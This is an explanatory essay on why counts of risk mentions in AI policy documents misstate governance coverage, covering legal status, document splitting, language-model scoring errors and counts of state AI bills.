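# Why counting mentions of a risk in policy documents misleads about coverage

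## What does it mean to say that policy documents cover a risk?

Researchers who study AI policy often gauge how far governments have dealt with a risk by counting how many laws, bills, standards and guidelines mention it, and they usually call the result "coverage". In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) reviewed 684 AI documents from the United States federal government and found that 332 mention attacks on AI systems or the weaknesses that attackers exploit. This was just under half of the documents, the highest figure for any of the 24 risks in the study. Of the documents that mention the risk, 73 set out measures against such attacks in detail, while the other 259 give the subject a few sentences at most.

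Three percentages, all correct, can therefore describe how well federal policy covers this risk. About 49% of the documents mention it, a figure Hung and colleagues call breadth, and 11% treat it in detail. Among the documents that mention it, 22% treat it in detail, which they call depth. None of these figures is the share of documents that require anyone to do anything, because the 684 documents include proposals as well as enacted law.

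A mention is any reference to a risk in a policy document, whatever its legal effect, while coverage is the claim that governance addresses the risk. In insurance, a covered loss is one that somebody has agreed to pay for, and the word keeps some of that meaning when it is used about policy. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group that maintains a widely used list of AI risks, publishes an online map that sorts more than a thousand documents by "risk coverage". Hung and colleagues, who built on that work, state that their own analysis "primarily measures documentary attention". A reader who sees only the headline percentage is likely to take it as evidence that governance addresses the risk.

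### Kinds of document and their legal force

The documents in such a collection, or corpus, vary a good deal in how binding they are. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI regulation, classes voluntary guidelines, international agreements and industry standards as soft law, and statutes and executive orders as hard law. The MIT AI Risk Initiative classifies documents as hard law if they create obligations that a court or an administrative authority can enforce, and as soft law if they rely on voluntary adherence or pressure from others. It has a third category for company policies and for experiments such as regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out products under a regulator's supervision.

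These labels sort texts by type, so a text can be labelled hard law even if it has no legal force. The Initiative applied them to AGORA, the archive from which Hung and colleagues also drew their 684 documents, and classified the overwhelming majority as hard law. Only 43% of the hard-law documents had become law. Another 46% were defunct and the rest were still proposals, so more than half had no legal force.

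A bill in such a collection can appear to offer strong protection before it has any legal force. *AI innovation and security executive order, Ghana's National AI Strategy, state docs*, an Emerging Technology Observatory bulletin on additions to the archive, describes the Algorithm Accountability Act, which reached the US Senate in November 2025. The bill would impose a duty of care on social media platforms in the design of their recommendation algorithms, make them liable for foreseeable bodily harm and let injured people sue for damages, but nobody can sue under it unless Congress passes it.

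Enactment does not show that a law covers a risk either, since its provisions may apply long after it enters into force. The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most of its provisions were due to apply two years later. A second regulation then postponed the dates for systems the Act classes as high-risk, according to the commentary site behind *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. A count of mentions can therefore include a duty years before any company has to comply with it.

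Voluntary documents can still matter. If a regulator adopts an industry standard, or a large customer writes one into its contracts, ignoring it costs money. But the standard's force then comes from the rule or the contract, so someone who reads only the standard will not see it.

### Preamble and operative text

Legal force also varies within a single document. The European Union's *Joint Practical Guide*, the official manual for drafting EU legislation, divides every act of general application into a title, a preamble, the enacting terms and, where necessary, annexes. The enacting terms are the articles, which contain the legislation proper. The preamble consists mostly of recitals, numbered paragraphs that give the reasons for the act. Recitals must use non-mandatory language and "shall not contain normative provisions or political exhortations".

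Suppose a recital in an act says that attackers can corrupt the data an AI system learns from. An article in the same act requires the maker to test the system against corrupted data before selling it and to keep the results for five years. Both mention the same risk, but only the article is an operative provision, meaning a part of a document that requires, forbids or permits something.

Recitals have some legal use. The British government's explanatory notes to the *European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018* (2018) describe them as "not themselves substantive provisions of law", but say that a reader may use them to establish a law's purpose when its wording is ambiguous. A recital about data corruption could therefore help a judge interpret an unclear article on security, but only if the law contains such an article.

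American bills have a counterpart in the "findings of Congress", which set out why legislators think a law is necessary. In *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, Arnold, Schiff and colleagues report that they told screeners to exclude documents that mention AI only in findings or in passing, and told annotators to consider only operative text when tagging a document's contents. The instruction to annotators applies to the archive's own tags, but the 332 comes from a later scoring exercise at MIT. Under the scoring rules that Hung and colleagues print, a brief mention of the risk earns "minimal coverage", with no restriction to operative text.

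Operative text can also lack specificity. Hung and colleagues describe documents that order somebody to draw up a roadmap for managing security weaknesses in AI systems but give no criteria for judging the result. Such a provision imposes a duty, but it leaves open who must do what, by when, and how anyone would judge compliance.

### From a mention to an effect

A policy that mentions a risk can still fail to reduce it at any of several later steps. First, an operative provision must place a duty on an identifiable person or organisation. The duty then needs a test, meaning a stated method of examining the AI system, preferably with a pass mark. Without a test, the company and the regulator have no way of agreeing on whether the company has met its duty. Somebody must also enforce the rule by inspecting, investigating and imposing penalties when they are due, which takes staff, money, technical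 expertise and access to the systems. Finally, companies must change what they do, and fewer people must come to harm as a result.

Professional evaluators of regulation use similar sequences. Susan Dudley, of George Washington University, describes a model that starts with a policy's design, followed by its implementation and enforcement, then changes in behaviour, and finally results for health and the environment. The textbook chapter *Evaluating policy effects* splits the final step into "impacts", which are changes among the people whose behaviour the policy targets, and "outcomes", which are what happens to the people it is meant to benefit. For example, a company might run every security test the law requires (an impact) while attackers get in as often as before (an outcome).

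The last step is also the hardest to attribute. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Processes Around the World* (2014), law professor Cary Coglianese, who advised the OECD on evaluating regulatory policy, warned that only careful research can pinpoint the effects of a particular regulatory procedure.

In *Measuring environmental policy change*, Knill, Schulze and Tosun (2011) objected to other researchers' habit of using pollution figures as a proxy for government policy. They argued that emissions also depend on the state of the economy and the mix of fuels, that countries measure them in different ways, and that nobody knows how long a new rule takes to affect them. Using clean-air rules from 24 advanced democracies between 1976 and 2003, they found no consistent association between the rules and emission levels. They concluded that emissions are a poor proxy for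 policy. It seems fair to conclude also that the rules alone would have been a poor guide to emissions.

Knill and colleagues also distinguish the density of a policy field, roughly the number of policies and instruments in it, from its intensity, which is how strict they are. A count of mentions doesn't measure even density, because density includes only policies that governments have adopted, and a mention may be in a bill that failed.

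Some scoring schemes give more points for provisions against a risk than for a mention of it. The forum post *Most AI governance doesn't govern* scored 21 governance instruments on 29 types of risk. An instrument got one point for mentioning a risk, two for including some provisions against it and three for also including a means of enforcement. The average score was 0.64, which is lower than the score for a mention alone.

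The chain is a list of things to check, and events need not follow its order. A company may improve its security because a bill looks likely to pass. A well-staffed regulator may pursue a careless AI developer under a consumer protection law that doesn't mention AI. Exceptions like these make it even harder to infer real conditions from the number of mentions.

### Validity

Social scientists call this a problem of validity, the degree to which a measure captures what it is said to measure. Validity differs from accuracy in the ordinary sense. If ten careful readers went through the 684 documents and all counted 332, the count would be perfectly repeatable, but it could still be a bad measure of how well the government protects anyone from attacks on AI systems.

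*Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier 2001) distinguishes four levels at which a researcher works. The first is the background concept, the loose set of meanings that people attach to a word such as "democracy" or, here, "coverage". The second is the systematized concept, the one explicit definition that the researcher picks from those meanings. The third is the indicator, the procedure for scoring cases, and the fourth is the scores it produces. Here the indicator is the number of documents in which a scorer finds the risk, and the score is 332. Validity concerns the fit between the scores and the explicit definition. Adcock and Collier advise keeping disputes over which definition to adopt separate from questions of validity.

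The concept of coverage is unsettled. The forum post *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* reports finding no agreed definition of adequate AI regulation. Researchers don't have to wait for one if they specify what they mean by coverage. A count of mentions is a reasonable indicator if coverage means how much attention a risk gets in federal documents, but a poor one if it means that federal rules protect people from the risk.

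Adcock and Collier test an indicator by asking whether it omits key elements of the concept and whether it includes elements that do not belong. They illustrate the first problem with research on democracy. Several prominent scholars included universal suffrage in their definitions of democracy but scored countries only on whether men could vote. By that standard, Switzerland had full suffrage long before 1971, when Swiss women gained the vote in federal elections. A count of mentions, read as a measure of protection, omits duties, tests, enforcement and resources, and it includes lapsed bills and recitals, which do not belong.

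### Two countries with the same count

In a hypothetical example, countries A and B have each published 20 documents on AI, and ten in each country mention attacks on AI systems. Breadth, the share of documents that mention the risk, is therefore 50% in both.

| Link | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | 10 of 20 documents | 10 of 20 documents |
| Duty | None: six lapsed bills, three strategies and a statute that raises the risk only in its preamble | One statute, in force, obliges makers of medical AI to secure their products; the other nine documents are strategies and guidelines |
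| Test | None | An outside laboratory tries a fixed list of attacks before sale, and the product fails if more than one in a hundred succeeds |
| Enforcement | Nothing to enforce | The regulator inspected 60 makers last year and fined four |
| Resources | No agency has the task | 35 inspectors, with a legal right to examine the products |
| Effect | Unknown, as nobody collects reports | Reported successful attacks on medical AI fell from 40 a year to 15 |

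Measuring depth as well as breadth would not fix the comparison. Suppose five of Country A's lapsed bills contained long, careful security provisions, while in Country B only the statute did. Country A would score 50% on depth and Country B 10%, even though nobody in Country A is required to do anything. The statute may have reduced attacks on Country B's medical AI, but they may also have fallen because attackers found easier targets.

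Real countries may not differ as starkly as these two. Legislators who often write about a risk might also be the ones who regulate it, and governments that publish many documents might also pay for inspectors. If mentions rose and fell with duties, tests, enforcement, resources and the harm prevented, a count would be a rough guide to these things even though it does not measure them. We need evidence to tell whether they do. The question is what a reader who knows that 332 of 684 documents mention a risk can infer about these things, and what that reader has to find out by other means.

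## How are coverage figures for AI risks made, and what do they show?

The figure of 332 federal documents that mention attacks on AI systems depends on choices made by three groups. Researchers at Georgetown and Purdue universities collected the documents, a team at MIT had a language model score each one against a list of risks, and Hung and colleagues then selected the federal documents and calculated the percentages.

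### From archive to score

The documents come from AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, which opened in July 2024 with several hundred entries and now has more than a thousand. Arnold and colleagues, who built it, include laws, regulations, standards and similar texts that "directly and substantively" address the development, deployment or use of AI. Their staff search official databases such as Congress.gov, other organisations' trackers and researchers' informal lists. One person then decides whether to include each document. A document can qualify without containing the words "artificial intelligence", so a rule about driverless cars can be included. Most laws that predate modern machine learning do not qualify, even where they apply to AI.

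An entry in AGORA may be only part of a law. The National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress passes every year, is a massive statute that is mostly unrelated to AI but contains AI provisions on various subjects. AGORA's staff split such acts into their separate AI portions and enter each portion as a document, so a single act can add several documents to the total from which Hung and colleagues calculate their percentages.

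AGORA's annotators read each entry in full and decide which of 77 codes apply, and a second annotator reviews their work. The codes cover risk factors, harms, fields of application, incentives for compliance such as fines and subsidies, and governance strategies such as evaluation. AGORA therefore already holds some information about testing and penalties, but its evaluation code does not distinguish provisions that require evaluation from those that only encourage it.

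The risk scores come from a separate project at the MIT AI Risk Initiative, whose list has 24 risks in seven groups, ranging from privacy leaks and fraud to the welfare of AI systems. Mylius, Slattery and colleagues published a pilot, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, in October 2025. According to CSET, the Georgetown research centre that took part, the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify more than 950 documents. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced an update in April 2026 that raised the number of documents to over 1,000 and added classifications by legislative status, stage of an AI system's life and technical scope.

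The researchers also changed the scale and the model's instructions between the two rounds. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, in the newsletter learnbydoingwithsteven, reports that they replaced five points with three, which they considered more reliable, and revised the instructions to make the model's scoring less overconfident. In the pilot, the most covered risks were governance failure, attacks on AI systems and lack of transparency. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now lists attacks first, followed by governance failure, lack of robustness, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. Since the collection had grown only a little, the new scale and instructions probably account for much of the change in ranking.

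On the current scale, a document scores 1 for a risk it does not mention. It scores 2, "minimal coverage", if it mentions the risk in no more than a few sentences and describes no specific measures. To score 3, "good coverage", it must describe comprehensive measures with clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more. Both a 2 and a 3 require the document to address the risk itself, not just the related subject. For example, a bill that sets up an AI oversight board does not count as covering "governance failure" unless it explains how oversight might fail.

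This scale combines a provision's specificity and length, and some provisions have one without the other. Suppose one sentence in a statute bans the sale of software that clones a person's voice without that person's consent. The sentence contains a specific measure, so it doesn't fit the definition of minimal coverage, but it is too short and has too little procedure for good coverage. A ten-page voluntary guide to preventing voice fraud could easily score 3.

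### Mentions and detail in 684 documents

Hung and colleagues kept the 684 documents in the scored collection that federal authorities had proposed or enacted and whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The table gives their results for the ten risks with the most mentions and for five of the others.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that treat it in detail | Depth |
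|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI systems and security weaknesses | 332 | 73 | 22.0% |
| Governance failure | 267 | 107 | 40.1% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 | 27.2% |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 41 | 16.3% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 | 26.1% |
| Lack of transparency | 163 | 72 | 44.2% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 | 38.8% |
| Disinformation and surveillance at scale | 130 | 50 | 38.5% |
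| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 | 32.5% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 | 42.9% |
| Toxic content | 38 | 17 | 44.7% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 | 26.3% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 | 5.3% |
| Interactions among several AI systems | 9 | 1 | 11.1% |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 | none |

The ranking of the risks depends on the measure used. "Competitive dynamics" is the risk that companies or states racing one another will release unsafe systems. Of the 23 risks that at least one document mentions, it ranks fourth by number of mentions, ninth by number of detailed documents and nineteenth by depth. Attacks on AI systems rank first by mentions but seventeenth by depth.

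Toxic content, AI pursuing its own goals and environmental harm each have 38 mentions in federal documents. Seventeen of the documents on toxic content set out detailed measures, compared with two of those on environmental harm. Anyone who looked only at mentions would conclude that the documents deal with these risks equally.

For every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mention it treat it in detail. Hung and colleagues suggest that legislators may want flexibility, be wary of legislating beyond their technical expertise, or expect existing rules to cover the risk. The brevity could also indicate what they call symbolic governance, in which a document acknowledges a risk without creating any enforceable requirement, though they add that length and specificity alone can't establish this.

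Some of the depth figures are unreliable. Only one of the nine documents on interactions among AI systems is detailed, so adding another detailed one would nearly double the depth. "Governance failure" has the most detailed documents of any risk, but an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* page warned that the language model did not interpret that category well enough for it to be ranked among the most covered.

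The appendix to Hung and colleagues' paper also swaps the descriptions of two risks. The entry for "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" describes cyber weapons and weapons of mass harm, and the entry for "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm" describes fraud. This may only be a slip in preparing the table. But if the language model used the same swapped descriptions, the 160 mentions counted for fraud are actually mentions of weapons, and the 112 counted for weapons are actually mentions of fraud.

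Hung and colleagues also report which parts of the economy the documents discuss. National security appears in 415 documents and is discussed in detail in 282 of them. Public administration and scientific services each appear in 392, but public administration is discussed in detail in 269 and scientific services in only 161. Health care appears in 170 documents, with detailed discussion in 67, and finance and insurance appears in 93, with detailed discussion in 36. Much of the detail is therefore about the government's own work.

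### Comparing documents with expert opinion

A risk that few documents mention may not need more attention. To get an independent view of where the dangers lie, Hung and colleagues used a survey of 272 experts by the MIT AI Risk Initiative from late 2025. It was a Delphi study, in which panel members answer questions anonymously over several rounds, so that they can revise their answers without deferring to whoever has the most authority. The experts rated how vulnerable each of 14 sectors is to each of the 24 risks, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely).

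Finance and insurance received a median rating of 5 for 17 of the 24 risks. Fraud is one of them, yet only 20% of the documents that mention fraud also mention the finance sector. To turn such contrasts into scores, Hung and colleagues rescale the expert rating to run from 0 to 1 and subtract what they call the sector share:

rescaled vulnerability = (rating − 1) ÷ 4

sector share = documents that mention both the risk and the sector ÷ documents that mention the risk

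attention divergence = rescaled vulnerability − sector share

Their second score also takes account of depth, which here means the share of documents mentioning both the risk and the sector that provide good coverage:

adjusted depth = 0.1 + (0.9 × depth)

coverage value = √(sector share × adjusted depth)

integrated governance divergence = rescaled vulnerability − coverage value

The square root of a product of two numbers is their geometric mean. Hung and colleagues prefer it to an ordinary average because it penalises a sector that does well on one number and badly on the other. The 0.1 in the adjusted depth is a floor that prevents a coverage value of zero for a sector that many documents mention but none treats in detail.

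For finance and fraud, the rating of 5 becomes a rescaled vulnerability of 1. The sector share is 0.20, so the attention divergence is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. Suppose that 30% of the documents mentioning both are detailed. The adjusted depth is then 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.30) = 0.37, and the coverage value is √(0.20 × 0.37), or about 0.27. The integrated divergence is therefore about 0.73, which is smaller than the 0.80 for mentions alone, even though most of these documents treat the subject thinly.

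This happens because a geometric mean always lies between the two numbers that go into it. If the adjusted depth is higher than the sector share, the coverage value is also higher than the share. Even if only 5% of the documents on a risk mention the sector and none gives details, the floor raises the coverage value to about 7%. For a sector that many documents mention, the coverage value falls below the share. A share of 0.60 with the same depth of 30% gives a coverage value of about 0.47. This fits with Hung and colleagues' finding that the gaps for the information sector and national security, both widely mentioned, look wider once depth is included.

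Multiplying the share by the unadjusted depth would be simpler, and would give 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, the proportion of all the documents on fraud that both mention finance and provide detail. About 32 of the 160 documents mention finance, and about ten of those are detailed. A reader who saw a coverage value of 27% would probably imagine more than ten documents.

Each sector has 24 divergences of each kind, one for every risk, and Hung and colleagues combine them into a single figure, the root mean square:

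composite score = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + d₂₄²) ÷ 24)

Squaring gives large gaps more weight than small ones. It also removes the minus signs, so a sector's score rises whether it gets more or less attention than its vulnerability would suggest. In practice most of the gaps are positive, since the experts rated most sectors fairly vulnerable and few documents discuss every sector.

However, a zero gap isn't a sensible target, because a sector with a rating of 5 reaches it on the first score only if every document on the risk mentions that sector. If Congress took up a new bill about fraud against hospital patients, the gap for finance would widen slightly, because the bill would be one more document on fraud that doesn't mention finance. A document can also mention both fraud and finance without discussing fraud in finance. For example, a long national strategy might cover scams against pensioners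 in one chapter and insurers' use of AI in another.

Finance has the widest gap between sectors' risks and their coverage when only mentions are counted, and finance and health care have the widest gaps when depth is included. When Hung and colleagues lowered the floor from 0.1 to 0.05, health care and national security swapped places, but the ranking otherwise changed little. Leaving out AI welfare, which no document mentions, also changed little. These checks suggest that the ranking doesn't depend on either choice, but they can't show that it reflects how well the law protects each sector.

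When Hung and colleagues explain their method, they say that the composite scores rank sectors against one another and do not measure the absolute size of any gap in governance. They also caution that a high score does not automatically mean insufficient oversight, "nor does extensive coverage guarantee effective governance in practice". One limitation they mention is that a narrow document counts as much as a major executive action. They are less guarded in their discussion, where they write that some sectors are "not receiving the regulatory attention commensurate with their rated vulnerability". Their evidence concerns attention in documents written about AI, and they acknowledge that finance and health care are heavily regulated in general.

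### Counting laws and debates

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report on the state of AI, uses a simpler method, counting laws that concern AI without recording which risks they address. For its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), Stanford HAI searched legislation in 114 countries for the term "artificial intelligence" and found 204 laws passed since 2016 in 39 of those countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers only the G20 countries and takes its figures from Digital Policy Alert, an independent project that records changes in digital policy. Buza and Taha's *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (2026) describes the project as monitoring more than 60 jurisdictions daily and linking each finding to an official government source.

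The two editions give quite different totals for the same countries:

| Country | Laws passed 2016–24, 2025 edition | Laws passed 2016–25, 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 25 |
| Russia | 20 | 5 |
| South Korea | 13 | 17 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 6 |
| Japan | 4 | 10 |

In the 2025 edition of Stanford HAI's count of laws passed, Russia was level with Portugal in second place, but a year later it had fewer laws than France, Italy or Japan. The count is a running total and the later edition covers an extra year, so nothing the Russian parliament did could have lowered Russia's figure. Stanford HAI notes that its method has changed.

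Counts from different projects differ even more. On the page with its April announcement, CSET also refers to an analysis of 147 AI-related laws in AGORA that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. That is almost six times the 25 that Stanford reports for the United States over a longer period. This must be partly because AGORA divides large acts into separate entries, while Stanford counts each act once.

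Some of the laws in Stanford's count have little to do with regulating AI. Its 2025 edition includes a French law on access to cultural works that created a new media regulator and mentions AI as a tool the regulator may use to detect piracy. A $1.26 billion Massachusetts act to modernise the state's information technology set aside $25 million, about 2% of the total, for AI and machine learning in state government. Counting laws this way gives such an act the same weight as Colorado's law on AI systems that make decisions about jobs, housing and medical care.

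Stanford HAI warns in its 2026 edition that volume is "not a measure of significance", since one major law can have more effect and more enforcement behind it than dozens of narrow ones. It also advises readers to treat the number of countries with a national AI strategy as a sign of "policy intent rather than actual progress". Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026), which republishes the G20 data, gives a similar warning about bill counts and describes how the data are collected. Automated searches of legislative websites look for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", an AI system analyses the texts, and people check the results.

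The 2025 edition also counted how often legislators talk about AI. It found 1,889 mentions in the proceedings of 75 countries and territories in 2024, up 21.3% from 1,557 the year before. A "mention" is a legislative session in which the term "artificial intelligence" comes up at least once, so a day-long debate on AI safety counts the same as a passing reference in a speech about farm subsidies. The 2026 edition instead counts witnesses at congressional hearings on AI. There were five in 2017, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025, and 37% of those in the current Congress came from industry.

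Stanford's count of American federal regulations hardly changed between the two editions, from 59 in 2024 to 58 in 2025. Yet federal policy changed direction in early 2025, when the Trump administration revoked the Biden administration's main executive order on AI. The regulations that the 2026 edition highlights for 2025 include an order directing agencies to suspend or rescind actions taken under the Biden order, and another setting up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

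## How accurate are the counts, taken only as counts?

The figure of 332 out of 684 could mislead even a reader who wants to know only how much attention federal documents pay to attacks on AI systems, not whether they protect anyone. AGORA may hold an unrepresentative selection of documents or divide them in a way that inflates the counts for some subjects, and the language model may misread them.

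### Where the documents come from, and how many are law

Most of the documents in AGORA are American, federal and in English, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative warns users not to take its results as representative of AI governance worldwide. The imbalance exists because Arnold and colleagues started with recent federal laws and regulations, which made up 140 of the 168 documents their staff had finished annotating by July 2024. A risk's ranking in the full collection can therefore change when staff move on to another country's laws, even if no government has changed its policy.

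Hung and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping only federal documents, although they note that AGORA may lack secret national security documents. Legal status matters more for their figures, which include bills. In the whole collection, 43% of hard-law documents have been enacted. If the same rate held among the 332 documents that mention attacks on AI systems, about 143 of them would be law.

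The Emerging Technology Observatory's site has an entry for a defunct bill that would have required the Secretary of Defense to try out AI software for managing work in depots and shipyards. A bill like this can add to the count more than once, because federal bills die at the end of the two-year Congress that received them and sponsors often reintroduce them in the next. Hung and colleagues study a period that touches four Congresses, so a sponsor who kept reintroducing a bill could add several documents to the total without changing the law.

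Other collections also mix law with proposals. Of 1,756 developments in Digital Policy Alert's data, 821 were still under deliberation, and 176 had the status "concluded" or "rejected". Stanford leaves proposals out of its count, and users of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's online charts can filter them out, so this error is fairly easy to avoid.

### What counts as one document

Hung and colleagues weight 684 documents equally. One of them is Section 14 of the Flood Level Observation, Operations, and Decision Support Act, which concerns a hydrology research fellowship at the National Weather Service and mentions AI as a possible research priority.

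Counts also depend on whether a large act is counted once or by section. The defence authorisation act for 2026 appears in AGORA as 37 separate sections, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory. One orders the Defense Department to remove AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek from its systems within 30 days. Another allows the Secretary of State to set up a programme encouraging diplomatic posts to use data and AI. Our World in Data cautions that counting each act once, as Stanford does, may understate how much policy governments are making.

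The choice has a large effect on American totals. In *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, the Emerging Technology Observatory breaks down the archive's 147 documents from laws Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Thirty-six came from 19 laws, and the other 111 came from that period's five annual defence acts. Counting whole laws would reduce the total to 24, close to Stanford's 25.

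Dividing acts into sections changes percentages as well as totals. Suppose Congress passes ten laws on AI, one of which is a defence act with 37 AI sections. Twenty of those sections mention attacks on AI systems, and one mentions environmental harm. Each risk also appears in one of the other nine laws. If each law counts as one document, each risk appears in two of the ten (20%). AGORA would count the 37 sections separately, giving 46 documents in total, with attacks in 21 (46%) and environmental harm in two (4%).

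Neither method is wrong, but they measure different things. AGORA's method counts the separate provisions that deal with a risk, and it gives a lot of weight to whatever Congress puts into its defence acts. This probably helps explain why Hung and colleagues find national security more often than any other sector. Weighting documents by importance would be better in principle, and Hung and colleagues recommend that future researchers look for a way to do it, but someone would have to decide how much weight to give a fellowship relative to an executive order.

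### When the model misreads a document

The MIT AI Risk Initiative says that its language model is prone to "over-attribution of coverage when governance-related language is present". The clearest case in the April 2026 update from MIT and CSET is "governance failure", which the model tends to record as covered when a document uses broad terms such as "risk management".

Two numbers describe how often a classifier makes mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of documents mentioning a risk that the model correctly flags. Specificity, which here has nothing to do with how exact a legal provision is, is the share of documents not mentioning the risk that the model correctly leaves alone. The share of documents that the model reports then follows from the true share:

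reported share = (true share × sensitivity) + ((1 − true share) × (1 − specificity))

Suppose 20 of 1,000 documents mention a certain risk, and a model detects mentions with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It finds 18 of the 20 but also wrongly flags 10% of the other 980, which is 98 documents. The reported count is therefore 116, or 11.6% of the documents, when the true share is 2%. If 500 documents mention the risk, the model misses 50 and wrongly flags 50, so the reported share is exactly right.

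| True share | Reported share | Flagged documents that don't mention the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11.6% | 84% |
| 10% | 18% | 50% |
| 25% | 30% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 75% | 70% | 4% |

False positives distort the counts of rare risks most, because the model can wrongly find a rare risk in the many documents that don't mention it. In this example, the most common risks look slightly rarer than they are, and the rarest look several times more common. A risk with a true share of 50% has 25 times as many mentions as one with a true share of 2%, but only about four times as many in the reported figures.

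The 50% figure is unchanged only because the two error rates are equal. A model that over-attributes has a lower specificity than sensitivity, and would inflate the reported shares of common risks too. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, it would report a true share of 50% as 55%.

Even when the model's errors cancel out in the total, it has still flagged some of the wrong documents, which distorts the figures for depth. Suppose 50 of the 332 documents flagged for attacks on AI systems do not mention such attacks, and the model gave all 50 the lower of its two scores for a mention. Removing them would raise depth from 22% (73 of 332) to 26% (73 of 282).

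Anyone who knows the two error rates can work backwards from the reported share. Epidemiologists use the same correction when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Error rates of 10% would barely change the count for attacks on AI systems, from 332 documents to about 330. The count for governance failure could change much more. If the model's sensitivity for that risk were 90% and its specificity 80%, the 267 reported mentions would correspond to about 186 real ones. Governance failure would then fall from second place to fourth, assuming the other counts were right.

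These error rates are only illustrations, and Hung and colleagues' own results rule them out for some risks. A model with 90% specificity would flag about a tenth of the documents even for a risk that none of them mentioned, yet ten of the 24 risks have a reported share below 10%. The model flagged only nine documents for interactions among AI systems and none for AI welfare. With both rates at 90%, the formula gives a true share of minus 11% for interactions among AI systems, which is impossible. For rare risks like these, the model's specificity must be well above 90%. It may still miss some documents that it should flag. If it caught only half of the documents on interactions among AI systems and made no false alarms, the true count would be 18.

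The correction therefore needs separate error rates for each risk. To estimate them, people would need to score a random sample of the documents on the same scale as the model, without seeing its scores. For rare risks a simple random sample would be inefficient, since 100 of the 684 documents would probably include only one or two of the nine. It would be better to read all nine and a random sample of the other 675, then weight the two groups by size.

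The sample would also have to be fairly large. Suppose people read 100 documents that do not mention a risk and find that the model was right about 90 of them. The 95% confidence interval for specificity would run from about 83% to 94%. If the reported share were 20% and the sensitivity 90%, the true share could then be anywhere from 4% to 17%.

The pilot's six documents may have been enough to choose between language models, but they are far too few to estimate error rates for 24 risks. If a model had agreed with the human reviewers about a particular risk on all six, its accuracy on that risk could still plausibly be as low as 61%. The MIT AI Risk Initiative is carrying out a systematic validation study and spot-checks for mistakes in the meantime. Nobody can correct the counts with confidence until the initiative publishes error rates.

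Human readers are also an imperfect standard. Arnold and colleagues had two separate pairs of annotators apply AGORA's codes to 21 documents. Agreement averaged 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but ranged from 0.43 to 1 for individual codes. A validation study would need to report how often its readers disagreed, because a model can't reliably match a standard on which people differ.

### A thousand state AI bills

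People who oppose regulation also use counts. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, and its supporters argued that the states had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year. The law firm Goodwin, in *Federal AI Moratorium Out, State AI Regulation Gold Rush In* (2025), called all of these "AI regulatory bills". The count was used here to measure the burden on companies, with many of the same errors.

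Steven Adler's *Mythbusting the supposed "1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation"* (2025) examined the bills and other people's analyses of them. Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, found that roughly 40% did not seem to be about AI. Of the rest, roughly 90% did not seem to impose specific requirements on AI developers, and some helped the industry. Out of 1,000 bills, that would leave about 600 on AI, with about 60 of those imposing specific requirements on developers. Adler also noted that roughly 80% of state bills never become law, and doubted that more than about 40 a year matter for the most advanced AI.

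Dean Ball, an early critic of the state bills, reached a similar conclusion, so it is not only the view of people sympathetic to regulation. In Hyperdimensional's *What's up with the States?*, Ball called the figure of 1,000 accurate but said that only several dozen of the bills were "substantively regulatory". Many of the others required a state agency to write a report, or created penalties for malicious deepfakes that existing law often already covered. Ball added that several dozen was still a lot of potential regulation.

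The year's final figures support the counts. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, reports that states enacted 136 of the 1,136 AI-related bills introduced in 2025. Of the new laws, 26 directly regulated AI companies, or about 2% of the bills introduced. Hayden also examined 276 state laws from 2023 to 2025 and found that 33 contained rules specifically for companies that develop or deploy AI. Another 43 were budget laws, including one that gave $3.5 million to the University of North Carolina for AI research. The total of 33 depends on a fairly narrow definition, since Hayden separately lists 69 consumer protection laws, some of which also restrict how businesses may use AI.

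The number of bills is also a poor guide to which states regulate most. The Consumer Federation of America (2025), which disputed the case for a moratorium, found that California and Illinois had the most active AI bills but ranked only 12th and 34th by the number signed into law.

Even the number of bills is uncertain. In March 2026 the White House adviser David Sacks said there were 1,200 state AI bills that year. The same month, the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) put the number at just over 800, using the National Conference of State Legislatures' tracker. The foundation is also wary of regulation and called 800 a remarkable volume, so politics doesn't explain the difference. The two counts may use different definitions of an AI bill.

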